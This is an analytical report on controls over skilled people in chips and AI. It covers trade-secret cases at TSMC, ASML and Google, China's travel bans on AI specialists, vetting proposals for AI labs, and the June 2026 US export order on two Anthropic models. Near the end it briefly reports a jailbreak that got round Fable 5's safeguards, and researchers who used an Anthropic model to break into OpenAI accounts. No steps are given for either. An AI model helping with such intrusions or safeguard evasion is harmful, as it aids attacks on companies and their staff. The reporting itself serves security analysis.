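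On 27 April 2026 the court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison. Three other TSMC engineers received six, three and two years. A subsidiary employee accused of destroying evidence received a suspended sentence. The court also fined the subsidiary NT$150 million, but the subsidiary can avoid the fine by paying TSMC NT$100 million in compensation and the treasury NT$50 million. The case was the first against a company under the core-technology provisions. All the defendants could appeal.

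A travel permit requirement would not have stopped Chen, because his new employer was a trusted supplier from a friendly country and he could get what he wanted without leaving Taiwan. Like A. Q. Khan, he kept asking former colleagues for details after he left, and his case confirms that someone who leaves can keep learning through friends who stay. TSMC's own monitoring eventually caught the requests, but only after well over a year. The fine may do more than the prison terms to prevent a repeat. Prosecutors charged his new employer with failing to supervise him, so a company that recruits from TSMC now has a financial reason to ask where its new employee's information comes from.

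### ASML's former engineers in Shenzhen

ASML has never sold a customer in China its most advanced machines, which print chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch government has barred such sales since 2019. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a team of former ASML engineers had completed a prototype EUV machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government wanted chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

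The recruits included recently retired Chinese-born ASML engineers, who knew a great deal and had fewer professional obligations than current employees. One recruit received an identity card in a false name along with his signing bonus, then recognised former colleagues who were also using false names. Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light-source technology, joined a research institute in Shanghai, where his team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

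The controls described above did not apply to most of these people. The American rule does not cover a Chinese-born engineer who lives in the Netherlands, unless he is a US citizen or permanent resident. ASML says it cannot restrict where former employees work, and European privacy law limits how far it can track them. Its staff promise to keep secrets, but ASML has found the promise hard to enforce abroad. In 2019 it won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer whom it accused of stealing trade secrets. He declared bankruptcy and kept working in Beijing with government support.

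Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) quoted a China watcher who suggested that the Dutch authorities had committed a "massive security failure". That is harsh if it means officials should have stopped retired engineers from moving, because they apparently had no law that would have let them. It would be fairer to blame them for not creating one, since recruiters from Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that coordinates much of the effort, had been approaching ASML's staff since at least 2020. The Dutch defence ministry said it was developing rules for research institutions to screen staff before giving them access to sensitive technology. Such screening might catch people who already plan to leave when they arrive, but it would miss those who only decide to leave at retirement.

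### Hired people, bought machines and local training

Reuters' sources said that reverse-engineering the machine would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. The sources were anonymous, and nobody outside the secret project can check their claim. It is plausible, though, because an EUV machine fires a laser at drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second, and ASML took from 2001 to 2019 to get from its first prototype to commercial chips. Jeff Koch, an analyst who used to work at ASML, pointed out that China also has the advantage of knowing that EUV works. Soviet bomb-makers had a similar advantage after Hiroshima.

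The veterans also needed parts, which the project took from older ASML machines and bought second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the buyer. About 100 recent graduates take lithography machines apart and reassemble them while a camera films each desk, and they earn a bonus for each component they reassemble. This is an attempt to record tacit knowledge so that others can use it, and to train people who have never worked at ASML. The machine's greatest weakness is its optics, which depend on mirrors that ASML's German supplier Zeiss takes months to make. Hiring people from ASML has so far not solved this problem.

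The prototype has contributed nothing yet to the chips that China sells. SMIC makes its advanced processors on older machines that print with deep ultraviolet light, and China bought most of them legally. Chinese factories have at least 340 of these machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023, according to the Hindustan Times article. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2024, as Chinese companies stocked up. The yield for advanced chips made on these machines is about 40 per cent, compared with the usual 80, and a broker's analyst believes that Chinese chipmakers cannot use them to shrink their circuits any further.

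Most of China's current output of advanced chips therefore depends on the machines. Without them, Liang would have had nothing to work with at SMIC. Skilled people explain how far and how quickly SMIC got with machines that others considered too old for the job. They have contributed more to China's effort to build its own lithography machine, because China could not buy a complete one, but the value of that contribution depends on whether the prototype ever makes chips in quantity.

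Local training is harder to measure, partly because foreign-trained people did some of it. Thousands of engineers in China work on the wider semiconductor effort, and Chinese suppliers' share of the country's spending on chipmaking tools grew from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026. Staff at AMEC, one of those suppliers, have had two decades to learn from Yin and the other returning engineers, and they would have kept what they had already learned even if every American had been removed from the company in 2022.

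## China's travel controls on AI specialists

While China was recruiting retired ASML engineers to work in Shenzhen, it was trying to stop foreign companies from recruiting its own AI specialists. In March 2025 officials advised leading AI executives not to visit the United States. By September 2026 some of China's top AI specialists needed permission for any trip abroad, and in some cases so did their spouses and children.

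Most of what outsiders know about these controls comes from people who spoke to journalists anonymously. A separate border regulation, which took effect on 15 September 2026, is public. It lets officials stop people who have broken certain rules, whereas under the travel controls officials decide who needs permission to travel by judging how important a person is.

### The first warnings

China had restricted the travel of nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state companies for years. State employers also hold many employees' passports. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) describes how this practice spread from high-level officials to lower-level staff, including those at schools, universities and hospitals. The authorities say it prevents corruption and leaks of state secrets.

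People at private technology companies had more freedom. Some AI engineers had to report their trips abroad but did not necessarily need approval. The March 2025 advice was not a ban either. Officials worried about data leaks, technology theft and foreign companies poaching staff, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*.

### The Manus founders

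Manus makes an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human help. It launched the product in March 2025 and moved its headquarters to Singapore. *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Chinese start-ups find it easier to raise foreign money there. Manus also cut most of its staff in China and stopped offering its service there. In December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying Manus for a reported $2 billion. Meta said that Manus's "exceptional talent" would join its team.

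In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the purchase complied with Chinese rules on export control, technology trade and overseas investment. Two months later the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, from Singapore to Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of investment rules, then told them they could not leave the country. The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*, citing the Financial Times, reports that they had not been charged. They could still travel inside China, according to Mint's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country*.

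On 27 April the Commission announced an order to undo the purchase, and Meta did not contest it. In September Manus announced that it was independent again (Global Times, *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*). Most of its earlier investors, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, had planned to join its managers in buying it back at about the price Meta paid. In August the Financial Times reported that Beijing intended to lift the travel ban once the deal was undone, and that Xiao had told staff he expected to return to Singapore soon (summarised in RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA*). It is not clear whether he and Ji have since left China.

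The exit ban gave Chinese officials leverage over a company whose headquarters and main engineers were already abroad. Meta had bought Manus partly for its people, so the purchase was worth less if the two most important could not leave China. Nobody has shown that the ban is why Meta complied, and the order to undo the deal may have been enough.

China got only part of what it might have wanted. It removed the Manus team from an American employer, but Manus still operates from Singapore. Meta had also built Manus's technology into its own products, including its advertising systems. Manus had to delete some user data as part of the separation, but Meta's engineers kept what they had learned from the team over several months.

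The method may also work less well a second time. Xiao and Ji went to Beijing when the Commission summoned them, but the next founder summoned from Singapore will know what happened to them. Some founders may still go because they have relatives in China or because their companies, like Manus, have affiliates registered there.

### Permission to travel

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that Chinese government agencies had begun requiring some AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad. The specialists included founders, researchers and executives. Bloomberg's sources said the policy was not necessarily a response to the Manus deal. The Straits Times carried the story as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*.

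Officials choose whom to list by how important they think each person is to the country, not only by rank or employer. In principle, a researcher who knows how to fix a failing training run could be on the list while a more senior manager at the same company is not. This targets scarce specialists more directly than the American chip rule, which covers all US citizens and permanent residents regardless of skill. But officials must know whose skills are hard to replace, and Bloomberg's sources did not explain who decides this or on what evidence.

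They also could not say how many people the list would eventually cover, or which jobs and levels of seniority. The reports give no figure for refusals either, so it is unclear whether the approval requirement is a formality, a near-total ban or something in between. If officials approve most trips, the requirement may mainly show them where people are going and whom they plan to meet.

An approval requirement can catch a lone traveller as well as a group like the missile specialists whom Russian officers stopped at the airport in 1992. But it is harder to end than the Soviet waiting period for captured German scientists. China wants its AI specialists to keep working on the latest models, so their knowledge stays current and there is no obvious date when it would be safe to let them go.

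In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the authorities had extended the approval requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips (The Business Times, *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, 2026). Agencies had already notified several people and planned to add more. It was unclear whether the requirement applied to the families of everyone on the original list.

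The likely purpose is to ensure that specialists return from approved trips, since few people would emigrate without their children. China had tried something similar with rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, after foreign companies began recruiting its engineers. Asia Times (2026) describes trial measures in parts of the country that required relatives of core staff to apply well before going abroad. Employees in key posts had to tell the Communist Party if their children planned to study overseas, and some could not work for similar foreign companies for three years after leaving their jobs.

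### The border regulation of September 2026

On 31 July 2026, the State Council, China's cabinet, published a regulation on leaving and entering the country. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), an edited translation, gives the main provisions. Article 4 sets out three situations in which officials can stop a Chinese citizen from leaving.

| What the person has done | Who decides | How long the ban lasts |
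|---|---|---|
| Served administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
| Broken the law abroad in a way that endangers national security and interests | A central government department, or the government of the person's home province | Six months to three years after returning to China |
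| Broken rules such as those on export control or technology trade in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another central government department | No period stated |

The provision on technology matters most for AI specialists and is the loosest of the three. It requires only a violation that "may" endanger security, with no need for a conviction or prior penalty, and it does not state when a ban ends.

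The regulation still does not allow officials to keep someone in China solely because of their occupation or employer, and it creates no general system of exit approval, according to Song and Guan (2026) of the law firm Han Kun. If they are right, the approval list for AI specialists must have some other legal basis, which Bloomberg did not identify.

One possible legal basis is the Exit and Entry Administration Law, which already let the authorities bar any citizen who might endanger national security or interests from leaving. Because of that older power, the regulation changes less than some commentary suggests. Observers quoted by Asia Times thought officials could previously stop someone from leaving only during a criminal investigation, but officials had kept Xiao and Ji in China without announcing one. The regulation does make it explicit that breaking technology rules can lead to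 an exit ban, and it names the commerce ministry among the authorities that can impose one.

The reach of China's export controls depends on what counts as exporting technology. Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether a conversation, remote access to a computer or a laptop in someone's luggage could transfer controlled technology abroad. They also recommend particular care when a core team relocates or an employee joins a foreign competitor. China was considering adding AI agents to its export control list by the summer of 2026, according to the Financial Times. If it does, a start-up that follows Manus to Singapore could break export rules by moving its engineers, and the engineers could face exit bans.

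Officials must normally tell a banned person in writing the facts and reasons behind the ban and how to challenge it. They can skip this if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation. Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Associated Press that national security is now defined so broadly that people could easily lose even these basic protections (ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026)). People cannot look up whether they are banned, and usually find out when they apply for a passport or try to leave, according to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline (*China tightens travel restrictions for citizens*).

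Human Rights Watch argues that such vague grounds violate the right to leave one's country, which international law lets states limit only when necessary and proportionate. It also reads Article 5 as allowing officials to keep foreigners on Chinese sanctions lists from leaving, but the text covers refusing them documents or entry. China uses other means to stop some foreigners from leaving. In July 2025 it blocked an American government employee and an executive of the bank Wells Fargo from leaving, though neither faced criminal charges.

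### Are ordinary travellers affected?

The announcement alarmed many people in China who had nothing to do with technology. A week before the regulation took effect, the Cyberspace Administration, which monitors online discussion, said the rules targeted people involved in illegal cross-border activities, not citizens with legitimate reasons to travel (ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026)). A government website that rebuts rumours also denied that the rules restricted ordinary citizens, but said they were a precaution against a much vaguer group, "individuals with unusual travel patterns".

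Much of the regulation supports the government's account. It also covers travel warnings, false visa applications and agencies that arrange papers for emigrants. Officials said it would help protect people from the scam gangs that lure Chinese workers abroad. It does not require ordinary tourists to get a new kind of permission.

Whether an engineer can rely on the reassurance, though, depends on how officials use their discretion. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore said in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that outsiders would not know how China applies its "wide remit" until there were cases.

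### Who stays and who leaves early

China has good reason to think that foreign companies want its specialists. A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times said that American and Japanese rare earth projects in Australia and Texas relied on Chinese engineers to solve purification problems. In its announcement about Manus, Meta stressed the people it was getting as well as the product. A ban on leaving stops specialists from joining a foreign laboratory and teaching its staff, and an approval requirement also makes it harder for them to meet recruiters on a short trip.

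The controls could nevertheless make Chinese AI companies less attractive to work for. Bloomberg reported that the controls might hurt recruitment and retention, and that engineers with international ambitions might have to choose between staying in China and leaving earlier in their careers. Officials put people on the list only after they become important, so a promising graduate can still leave freely but might not be able to in five years. American AI companies already employ many researchers who studied in China, so such a graduate may well know someone who can help them find a job.

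A specialist who stays may lose touch with colleagues elsewhere. Researchers who need approval for each trip may miss conferences. Song and Guan advise companies to keep written records of sensitive employees' travel and to limit what they may discuss. Some of this caution protects real secrets, but it also keeps Chinese researchers from gaining tacit knowledge through contact with others, and China still wants to learn from foreign laboratories.

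Investors have reason to be wary too. Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, led a funding round for Manus around the time the company moved its core team to Singapore, and other Chinese founders saw Manus as a model. After the Meta deal, Beijing moved to limit American investment in sensitive technology companies. Foreign investors now have to consider that China might block the sale of a start-up even after it has moved abroad, and might keep its founders in the country while officials decide. This makes relocation less useful to founders who want foreign money, which is probably part of the intention. It may also encourage the most determined founders to start their companies abroad, with no Chinese staff or affiliates for officials to investigate.

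Little evidence yet shows which effect is larger. Bloomberg described early departures as a possibility, and its reports in May and September gave no count of engineers who had left, come home or turned down a foreign job. Departures among listed specialists could fall sharply even if they wanted to leave, because they need permission to go. Tracking where China's best AI graduates take their first jobs would be more informative, because officials don't yet have a reason to put them on the list.

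## Vetting and leaks at American AI companies

Unlike China, American AI companies cannot order researchers to stay in the country. In California, where most of the leading companies have their headquarters, they usually cannot stop a researcher from joining a competitor either. They can choose whom to hire, what each employee sees and how closely to watch for leaks. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer over a recording device hidden in a conference room. Some former employees said they were not surprised.

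### What an insider can take

The most obvious target is a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it. But weights fill a very large file, which makes them easier to guard than most secrets. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and the only connection out of the computers that hold them carries 100 kilobytes a second, copying them out would take almost four months.

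A few pages describing a training method would pass through the same connection in about a second. Companies have many such secrets, including code, choices of training data and designs for the computer systems used for training. If a rival has the chips and people to use stolen methods, they may help it build the next model, whereas stolen weights let it run today's.

Researchers also carry know-how in their heads, such as which promising ideas failed and how to tell that a training run is going wrong before it wastes weeks of computing time. They can leave with this knowledge without copying anything, so controls on files don't stop them. Trade-secret law can protect a specific secret that someone has memorised, but it does not cover general skill, and a court may struggle to tell the two apart.

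### Job changes that the law protects

In the summer of 2025 Meta set up a new AI laboratory and recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and other competitors, reportedly offering some of them pay packages worth more than $100 million. OpenAI's research chief told his staff that he felt as if someone had broken into their home. But Meta was free to hire anyone who accepted. At least two of its recruits returned to OpenAI within weeks.

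California has refused to enforce most non-compete agreements since 1872. Companies there can sue former employees who take files, and several have, but they have much less to sue over when someone takes only experience. The Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Mint, describes litigation between OpenAI and Apple over claims that poached employees took confidential files to their new jobs. Elon Musk's xAI made a similar claim against an engineer who left for OpenAI.

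British courts will enforce a non-compete clause if they consider it reasonable. Employers there can also put departing staff on garden leave, which means paying them not to work. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, has reportedly kept some researchers away from competitors for up to a year. In AI, that is long enough for much of a researcher's inside information to lose its value, though it does little to erase skill. The Soviet Union's waiting period for captured German scientists had a similar effect. A year is also a long time for a scarce specialist to do no work, and a researcher who expects it may prefer to take a first job in California.

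A company and its government may see job changes differently. When a researcher moves from OpenAI to Meta, OpenAI loses an advantage but the United States loses nothing directly. Some scholars credit California's ban on noncompete agreements with helping Silicon Valley grow, because ideas spread when people move. The government's concern is that each move increases the number of people who know a given secret, which gives foreign recruiters more people to approach.

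### Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The trade secrets covered the chips, networking hardware and software that Google uses to train large models, but not model weights.

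While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors claim he did not tell Google about either company. He resigned in December 2023.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage charges required proof that he knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, found insufficient evidence of this and threw out all seven espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The ruling depended on what Ding intended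 while he was copying the files. In an application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, he said he wanted to help China match international levels of computing power, but he applied only in late 2023, months after the copying ended.

Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison (Atkins (2026), *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*), while Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement. On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year. That exceeded the recommended range of up to six months, which Chhabria thought too lenient, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing, and the State Department has since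 imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Four months earlier, a Taiwanese court had sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison for obtaining TSMC's secrets for a Japanese supplier. The two cases arose under different laws, but an American engineer weighing the risks would notice the difference in outcomes.

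Better vetting at the time of hiring would probably not have stopped Ding, because he began copying files three years after he joined. Export rules on foreign staff would not have restricted him either, since he had become a permanent resident in 2021. Google had a better chance of catching him during the year he was moving files, and it could also have let fewer people see them. Ding's lawyers argued that much of the material was available to a wide range of Google employees and contractors. The jury did not acquit him, but if the claim is true, it is a fair criticism of Google.

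### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI's security staff found a recording device in a San Francisco conference room where executives met and briefed government officials. On 9 October federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineering lead at the company. The criminal complaint accuses him of illegally intercepting conversations (Los Angeles Times, *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. He has pleaded not guilty to the single charge, which carries up to five years in prison.

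Senior officials treated the case as a matter of national security from the start. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, promised to protect American technology from foreign threats. But in November, prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'*.

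A week later they said investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of Alfozan's devices, allegedly including dozens of meetings at OpenAI, and had found trade-secret material on his computer. His lawyer expects most, if not all, of the government's concerns to prove unfounded. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse, who had refused bail in October, said that for now "there is no spy story" and ordered his release on a $1 million bond. EFE's *El saudí acusado de grabar reuniones de OpenAI afrontará juicio en enero* (2026) reports that Alfozan must wear an electronic monitor and may not contact OpenAI's employees. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

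According to a court filing, Alfozan had also searched for internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. The broadcaster NDTV reports that a member of the Saudi royal family, with whom he often spoke, had been trying to hire him for an AI company about to launch there. Even if this is accurate, it doesn't show that he recorded anything for someone else. AI engineers often receive job offers, and an offer from a foreign investor can look much like an approach from a foreign state. Alfozan had studied at MIT and worked in Silicon Valley for years, so an ordinary background check would probably have found little besides a successful career.

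Whoever planted the recorder wanted to capture conversations. A company can restrict who opens a document, but someone listening to its meetings can hear reasoning and doubts that nobody has written down.

### What OpenAI's staff had warned about

Some OpenAI employees raised concerns about security before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to a Reuters investigation that NDTV published in November 2026. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that employees took their concerns to top leaders and the board, and that some came away believing management cared more about keeping pace with competitors.

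Their main complaint was that too many people could see too much. OpenAI stored most of its code in one shared collection, and anyone with access to it could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Staff also kept research notes on Slack, a messaging service, and GitHub, a site for sharing code. In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about its GPT-4 model. OpenAI said the intruder had reached only Slack channels that were open to the whole company, which suggests that details of GPT-4 had been in channels every employee could read. Later in 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave some board members a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab".

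OpenAI replied that it is one of the world's most targeted organisations and invests heavily in security. It said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate collections with strict access controls, and that the shared collection contains no model weights or critical details of its models. It also said it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. Three of Reuters' sources said it had not done so before. One source said that in August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work.

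The former employees' complaints and OpenAI's answers could both be accurate, because the complaints mostly concern the past and the answers mostly describe current practice. But the former employees are anonymous, and they may hold grudges or not know what has changed since they left.

OpenAI also trains its staff to expect spies. In one scenario, a stranger at a playground befriends an employee who is there with a child and begins asking about work. The company tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office, to shield their screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards in case a spy has recruited a cleaner. Its security team covers insider risk, and Paul Nakasone, the former head of the National Security Agency, sits on its board. The Straits Times' *Help wanted* reports that AI companies have been hiring former intelligence officers, typically for $200,000 to $500,000 a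 year.

This training mostly prepares loyal employees to deal with outsiders. It would not have stopped Ding, who approached investors himself. It may still help by making employees more willing to report a colleague, but only if they expect the company to listen.

### Open research and the race to be first

AI companies inherited their habits from universities, where researchers share results and criticise one another's work. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of that openness because it attracts staff and may lead to breakthroughs. Compartmentalisation makes researchers slower to reuse another team's code, notice mistakes in it or learn that someone has already tried an idea.

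Oppenheimer made a similar argument at Los Alamos, but the laboratory was on a guarded site that residents could rarely leave. AI companies have had much of the same internal openness, but their employees go home each evening and can resign to join a competitor.

When every employee's account opens most of a company's code, an outsider needs to deceive only one employee to see as much as an insider. AI has made this openness riskier. The size and complexity of OpenAI's shared code may once have deterred intruders, but an AI agent can now search it for them. In July 2026 researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' accounts and reached the shared code from there. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had taken steps to prevent similar attacks.

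Competition makes it hard for any one company to slow down. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". A company that adds checks bears all of the delay, but other companies and the country share much of the benefit. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses this reasoning to argue that government should help pay for the most expensive protections.

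### Borrowing the government's background checks

Gekker and colleagues drew up their agenda with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. One of its proposals is to adapt government background checks for staff in sensitive posts at AI companies. Commercial checks typically cover only criminal records and past employment. Government investigators also look at debts, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media, and lying to them can be a crime.

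The agenda describes two ways the government could vet AI researchers. It could put them through the full security clearance process, or it could carry out selected parts, such as checking for links to foreign intelligence services, without issuing a clearance. The second looks more useful because only governments hold intelligence records, so a company cannot do that check itself. The case for copying the rest of the process is weaker. The experts who advised on biodefence laboratories found little evidence for the agenda's assumption that a review of someone's finances and character will reveal who might give in to a bribe or a threat. Harmful insiders are also so rare that most of the people flagged would be harmless.

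The agenda's own experts did not rate the idea especially highly, placing it tenth for cost-effectiveness and outside the ten most important priorities. Several authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies and could profit from some of the recommendations, though vetting is not among those singled out in the paper's disclosure.

The agenda also cites Ding as someone who stole secrets for China's benefit, but the judge found that prosecutors had not proved this. He is still a reasonable example of an insider threat, but his case is weaker support for checks aimed at foreign intelligence services.

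In June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, offered AI companies help with vetting. The value of this offer will depend on how many companies accept it and how much the government tells them. To protect their sources, officials may say that an applicant is a risk but not explain why. The company would then have to trust their judgment without seeing the evidence, as the Americans did when Britain cleared Fuchs, and a rejected applicant would find it hard to correct a mistake.

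### Five levels of sensitivity

In March, a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from leading AI companies published the first draft of a more detailed plan, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). Security Level 5 (SL5) means protection that could plausibly defeat the most capable states' top-priority operations, with budgets of up to $1 billion. The task force wants companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029.

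The draft sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels, based on the access it gives to the most important models and the systems that protect them. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the one American officials use for clearances.

| Level | Vetting beyond the form | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Baseline checks, somewhat deeper at level 2 | Confidentiality and monitoring |
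| 3 | Deeper checks | Also to report foreign contacts and limit outside jobs |
| 4 | Interviews with the employee and referees | Also to give notice of travel, and to have a second person authorise critical operations |
| 5 | Interviews with the employee and referees | Also to follow special procedures for guarding weights, and to accept restrictions after leaving |

The company would repeat the checks every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5. It would also monitor staff between checks, most intensively at the top level. Both measures address a weakness that the Ding case exposed, which is that an employee can pass every check when hired and change later. The duty to disclose outside jobs might also have given Google a reason to ask about his start-ups, or at least a simpler ground for dismissing him.

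Thiergart and colleagues call these levels the closest a private employer could come to government clearances, and they ask whether that is enough. A company can ask applicants about their foreign contacts but has few ways to tell whether they are hiding any.

The levels are still a proposal. The task force's team is building mock data centres with leading AI companies to test its designs, according to MATS, a research training programme. Gekker and colleagues say some of their vetting projects are only beginning or partly under way, and others need new laws or institutions. So far, companies have mostly put in place training, tighter limits on access to code and larger security teams.

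### What California lets an employer find out

California restricts what a company can learn by hiring an investigator. Its Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act covers reports on a person's character, reputation and way of life. The employer must tell the applicant about the report, get written permission and offer a copy. The investigator generally may not report an arrest that did not lead to a conviction, or a conviction more than seven years old. If a friend or neighbour says something damaging, the investigator must normally try to confirm it with someone else who has direct knowledge.

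These rules would allow most of what the SL5 draft proposes, but they would slow the interviews and let applicants see what others had said about them. That access protects applicants from errors like those behind some of the FBI's rejections of biodefence staff. The seven-year limit does not apply to employers that a government regulator explicitly requires to look further back. A federal vetting requirement could therefore let companies learn more about applicants than they may under a voluntary standard.

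Other laws also limit how far companies can copy government practice. Federal law bars most private employers from using polygraphs on job applicants. The SL5 draft's restrictions on people who leave a company would have to comply with California's ban on non-compete agreements, so a company could hold a former custodian of weights to a promise of secrecy but generally could not stop that person from working for a competitor.

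### Slower research and lost recruits

Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict controls on staff can slow research, deter the best recruits and create single points of failure. If only two people may handle a critical system, work on it stops when one is ill and the other resigns. Researchers who dislike the checks can usually find another employer, as the hiring contest of 2025 showed, and the strictest company would lose them first. A common standard would reduce that risk among American companies, but it would not stop researchers from leaving for other countries.

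Graded levels are supposed to limit these burdens by reserving the heaviest checks for a few people, but the SL5 draft may not achieve this. It places every terminal on its protected network inside guarded zones, which only people at level 5, the top level, may enter without an escort. If researchers needed the network every day, either many of them would have to go through the most intrusive checks, or those who had passed would spend much of their time escorting the others.

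## The June 2026 US order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models

Under the vetting plans for AI companies, each employer would decide whom to trust. For two weeks in June 2026, the US government made that decision for Anthropic, on the basis of nationality. It told the company that no foreign person could use its two newest models without a licence, so Anthropic had to bar its own foreign researchers from them.

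### One engineer and one secret

The order relied on the deemed-export rule. Suppose a Canadian engineer works in San Francisco on a temporary visa, and a colleague shows her a controlled design for a chipmaking machine. The law treats this as if the company had sent the design to Canada. If sending it there requires a licence, the company needs one before she sees it. Even if it doesn't, the company might still need a licence to show the same design to a Chinese engineer.

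The rule, quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, goes by a person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Someone born in China who later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian. Anyone who becomes a permanent resident of the United States is no longer a foreign person, so the rule stops applying to them.

### From 12 to 30 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It was a public version of a more capable model, Claude Mythos 5, and had safeguards to stop people from using it for hacking.

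At 5:21 pm in Washington on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He required the company to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or releasing it to any foreign person "wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its customers by nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers within hours. Its foreign staff also lost access.

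More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts wrote to Lutnick that Sunday in support of Anthropic, and the company's technical staff met Commerce officials on Monday. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), asking for the legal and factual basis of the order and whether other public models had the same abilities.

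On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed restricted, so for four days Anthropic's foreign researchers could use the more capable model but not the public one. This was probably because the government had approved the organisations receiving Mythos 5, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

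On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Anthropic had agreed to several security commitments.

### The security reason

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate worry was a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that Amazon had reported to the government.

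*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the jailbreak could help someone operate a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor flaws, which officials already knew about and other public models could also find.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would comply, but that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that the same standard would halt almost all new releases across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

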